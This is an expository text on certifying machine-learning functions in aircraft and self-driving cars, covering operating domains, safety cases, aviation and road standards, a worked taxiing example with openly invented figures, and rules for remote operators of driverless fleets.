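An approval can be very narrow. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* how Collins Aerospace and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on the evidence for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins described the network, its training and its operating conditions, and supplied test results. Aviation grades functions by design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no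 effect on safety. The altitude function is level D because it only gives advice, and the agreement wouldn't cover a network that steers the aircraft.

Some of the usual evidence for avionics software has little value for a neural network. Testers of conventional software check that they have exercised every part of the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that any input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve full coverage and reveal almost nothing.

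### The operating domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system may operate. For an aircraft function, Torens and Gupta (2025) suggest limits on altitude, lighting, weather and location, such as operating only between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m.

Developers of self-driving cars usually define the operational design domain through scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines it through parameters and the kinds of data a system can encounter. Numerical ranges make it easier to check whether test data cover the domain. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* reports that definitions for automated driving are often too vague for such a check.

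A developer whose controller fails in snow can exclude snow from the operating domain, but the system must then notice when it starts snowing. Torens and Gupta therefore list mandatory monitoring of the surroundings during operation as part of certification guidance. Tests just outside the domain mainly check the monitor and the fallback. Waymo's weather restrictions relied on official warnings, and streets in Atlanta flooded before the warning came.

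These examples set limits on the surroundings but not on the workload. A developer could add a maximum number of nearby pedestrians or a maximum age for camera images. An input flood would then take the system out of its domain, and a monitor could detect this by counting objects and checking timestamps.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with a test, proof or analysis. They often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which shows how the claims link to the evidence.

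*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes several projects that built such arguments. One project concerned a drone that inspects mines, where there is no GPS and the drone can lose its signal. To stay safe, the drone had to be able to retrace its path and land without help. The engineers analysed hazards such as collisions and fire, derived safety requirements from them, and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulator.

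Engineers working on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes also drew bowtie diagrams, which place a dangerous event between its possible causes and consequences and mark the safeguards on each path. Their evidence included checks of the network that interprets sonar images and of parts of the closed loop. In a third project, on a robot arm for catching space debris, the limits of the physical hardware caused problems for requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. A safety case based on simulation therefore needs separate evidence that the simulator matches the machine.

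### Which texts are binding

Most aviation texts on learned functions are guidance or drafts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance, but EASA uses it to set special conditions for individual projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA initially accepts only networks that learned from labelled examples before deployment, and none at levels A or B. The FAA instead develops its approach from individual projects such as the one at Collins.

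In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA has also proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving toward requirements for specific domains.

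The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint aviation standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft that is limited to supervised learning and to level C or below, and that leaves out security and human factors. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue won't cover controllers that learned by trial and error, because reinforcement learning is left for a later issue.

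ASTM F3269 is a standard for run-time assurance in aircraft. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when a system works as designed but can't handle the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing neural networks, including formal verification. All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

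The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, scheduled a vote on draft rules for automated driving systems for June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with audits of the developer, track and road tests, and monitoring after approval. UN vehicle rules bind only the countries that apply them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but its duties don't apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The article requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and allows backup plans as one way to achieve this. It will apply directly to some medical devices, but not to cars (including robotaxis) or civil aircraft, for which the EU relies on separate legislation to adopt similar requirements.

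| Text | Status | Tests outside the domain? | Numerical margin? | Overload and delay? | Fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance | Adverse and abnormal conditions | No, applicants derive their own bounds | Mainly through older software standards | Should fail safely under new kinds of attack |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Depends on the system's requirements | No, each system has its own thresholds | Mainly through older standards | Depends on the safety assessment |
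| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary | The monitor must catch unsafe behaviour | No | Recovery must start in time | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios | No, developers set targets | No separate requirement | One option |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Developers must consider inputs unlike the training data | No | Through the vehicle's safety requirements | One option |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | The case must cover leaving the domain | No | The case must cover timing | The case must cover responses to failures |
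| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Voluntary | Only if the chosen input set includes them | No | No | No |
| UN rules on automated driving | Draft, vote scheduled for June 2026 | Response to leaving the domain | No general margin | No separate limit | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, duties postponed | No specific test | No | Not mentioned | Optional |

None of the nine sets a general margin for robustness, and few address overload directly. Aviation partly covers overload through DO-178C, the standard for conventional avionics software. Developers who follow DO-178C examine the longest time a program can take to run and test the protection against control cycles that overrun. If a learned function's computing time depends on the scene, they also have to find the slowest scene.

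The ARP6983/ED-324 draft treats graphics processors, sensors and data links as hardware that fails at random. Overload doesn't fit this well, because the same crowded scene can slow the processor every time. A second processor of the same kind would protect against a random breakdown, but in an overload it might produce its output just as late.

### From one requirement to test results

In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) calls for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". Suppose a developer wants to meet this requirement for an aircraft that taxis by camera, like the one in Julian and colleagues' study. A monitor checks the images, and a fallback controller brakes if they look wrong. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline.

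The following figures are invented. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and is at most 1 metre off the centreline when mud covers the lens. In the worst case it then drifts sideways at 1 metre per second. Braking takes five seconds and adds another 2.5 metres of drift. This leaves:

time to detect the fault and start braking = (10 − 1 − 2.5) ÷ 1 = 6.5 seconds

The monitor receives one image per second and raises an alarm after three bad ones, which takes up to three seconds. The brakes need one more second to respond, so the aircraft stops in time. But if an overload doubles the interval between images, the alarm takes up to six seconds and braking can start as late as seven, which is too late. The developer must therefore provide evidence for the system's timing as well as its steering.

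| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller follows the centreline | Independent runs on new images from the whole domain | Failures stay below the agreed rate |
| Small image errors are harmless | Closed-loop proof, supplemented by a search for failures | Proof up to a stated pixel change, and no counterexample |
| The monitor reacts in time | Lens blockages that begin at different points in a run | An alarm within three seconds in every run |
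| Braking works without the camera | Physical trials from the worst permitted position | The aircraft stops within 10 metres of the centreline |
| The images arrive on time | The busiest scenes on the aircraft's own computer | No interval above one second, or a timer that starts braking |

The study by Julian and colleagues could support only part of this case. They ran 400 random simulations without a failure, which puts the failure rate below about 0.75% per run, but only in that simulator. Their search also found a failure when pixels could change by 0.028, so the developer couldn't claim that the controller tolerates changes that large.

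The tests must also use the final system. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA requires developers to show that converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer doesn't degrade the network's behaviour. If the developer later changes that computer, an analysis must establish which evidence is still valid. The developer would probably need to repeat the timing test.

Resistance to deliberate attacks needs separate evidence. In its second concept paper, EASA tells applicants to consider small input changes that cause large changes in the output. It adds that no known protection has proved effective in every case, so it wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

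A monitor can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the customary figure for a failure at level C. The developer would need about 300,000 failure-free hours to show this directly with 95% confidence. If the controller fails at most once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses at most 1% of those failures, the combined rate meets the limit. To show each of these with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 failure-free hours for the controller and about 300 failures, all caught, for the monitor.

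This calculation works only if the 300 failures resemble those the controller would have in use. If glare causes both the controller and the monitor to fail, a test with mud on the lens would overstate the monitor's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA doesn't lower a learned component's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

### Numerical thresholds or an argued case

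Some people want authorities to set numerical thresholds that every system must meet, while others prefer a safety case, which argues that a particular system is safe. The best reason for fixed thresholds is that the safety case is usually written by the developer who wants approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A threshold set by someone else makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

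Some road rules already contain such thresholds. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. If another vehicle cuts in clearly enough to be seen, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than:

(closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²)) + 0.35 seconds

This limit is the time a car needs if it starts braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds. If an overloaded car started braking only after 0.94 seconds, the average latency in one of the tracker attacks described earlier, it would still be closing at about 8.4 m/s when it hit the other vehicle. Testers can therefore use the rule to expose an overload, but only if they overload the car during the test.

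The best reason for an argued case is that no feasible test can establish the lowest failure rates. The customary limit for catastrophic failures in large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free hours. Regulators have traditionally controlled software errors through how developers build and check programs, without assigning the errors a failure rate. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* develops an argued case for a learned function at level A, which EASA currently excludes. The paper describes the approach as needing more work before it is robust and practical.

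Neural networks make this dispute harder to avoid. The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds. A network that misreads one image in 1,000 counts as correct only if someone has decided that error rate is acceptable. An argued case can justify that decision for a particular aircraft, but a universal limit would be too strict for some functions and too lax for others.

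Fixed numbers make most sense for timing, because testers can measure a command's delay in milliseconds on any machine, and the plant's physics determines how much delay is acceptable. Unfamiliarity has no comparable unit. A limit on pixel changes doesn't cover a horse on a motorway, so the developer has to argue that the monitor and the fallback can handle objects nobody listed. The authority can still require the developer to state all pass marks before testing begins.

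### Remote operation

The San Francisco outage raised the question of what regulators should require of remote staff. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, took effect in July 2026, about six months after the outage. It requires operators of driverless cars to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency services. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and operators then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave or avoid it.

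The two-minute limit addresses one problem from the outage, when dispatchers were still on hold after ten minutes. But the limit applies to the operator's instruction, and a car that is waiting for a remote worker's answer or stuck behind another car may not be able to carry out that instruction.

A limit on response times would need to specify the number of simultaneous requests for help. The company in the earlier fleet example would easily meet a one-minute limit on an ordinary day but fail to meet it during an outage. A regulator could require a drill in which the operator simulates requests from most of its fleet within a few minutes, while the phone line for emergency services is also in use.

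In aviation, EASA similarly warns that putting a human in the loop is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. For a robotaxi company, that would mean showing how many cars each remote worker can help during a citywide emergency, and what the remaining cars do while they wait.
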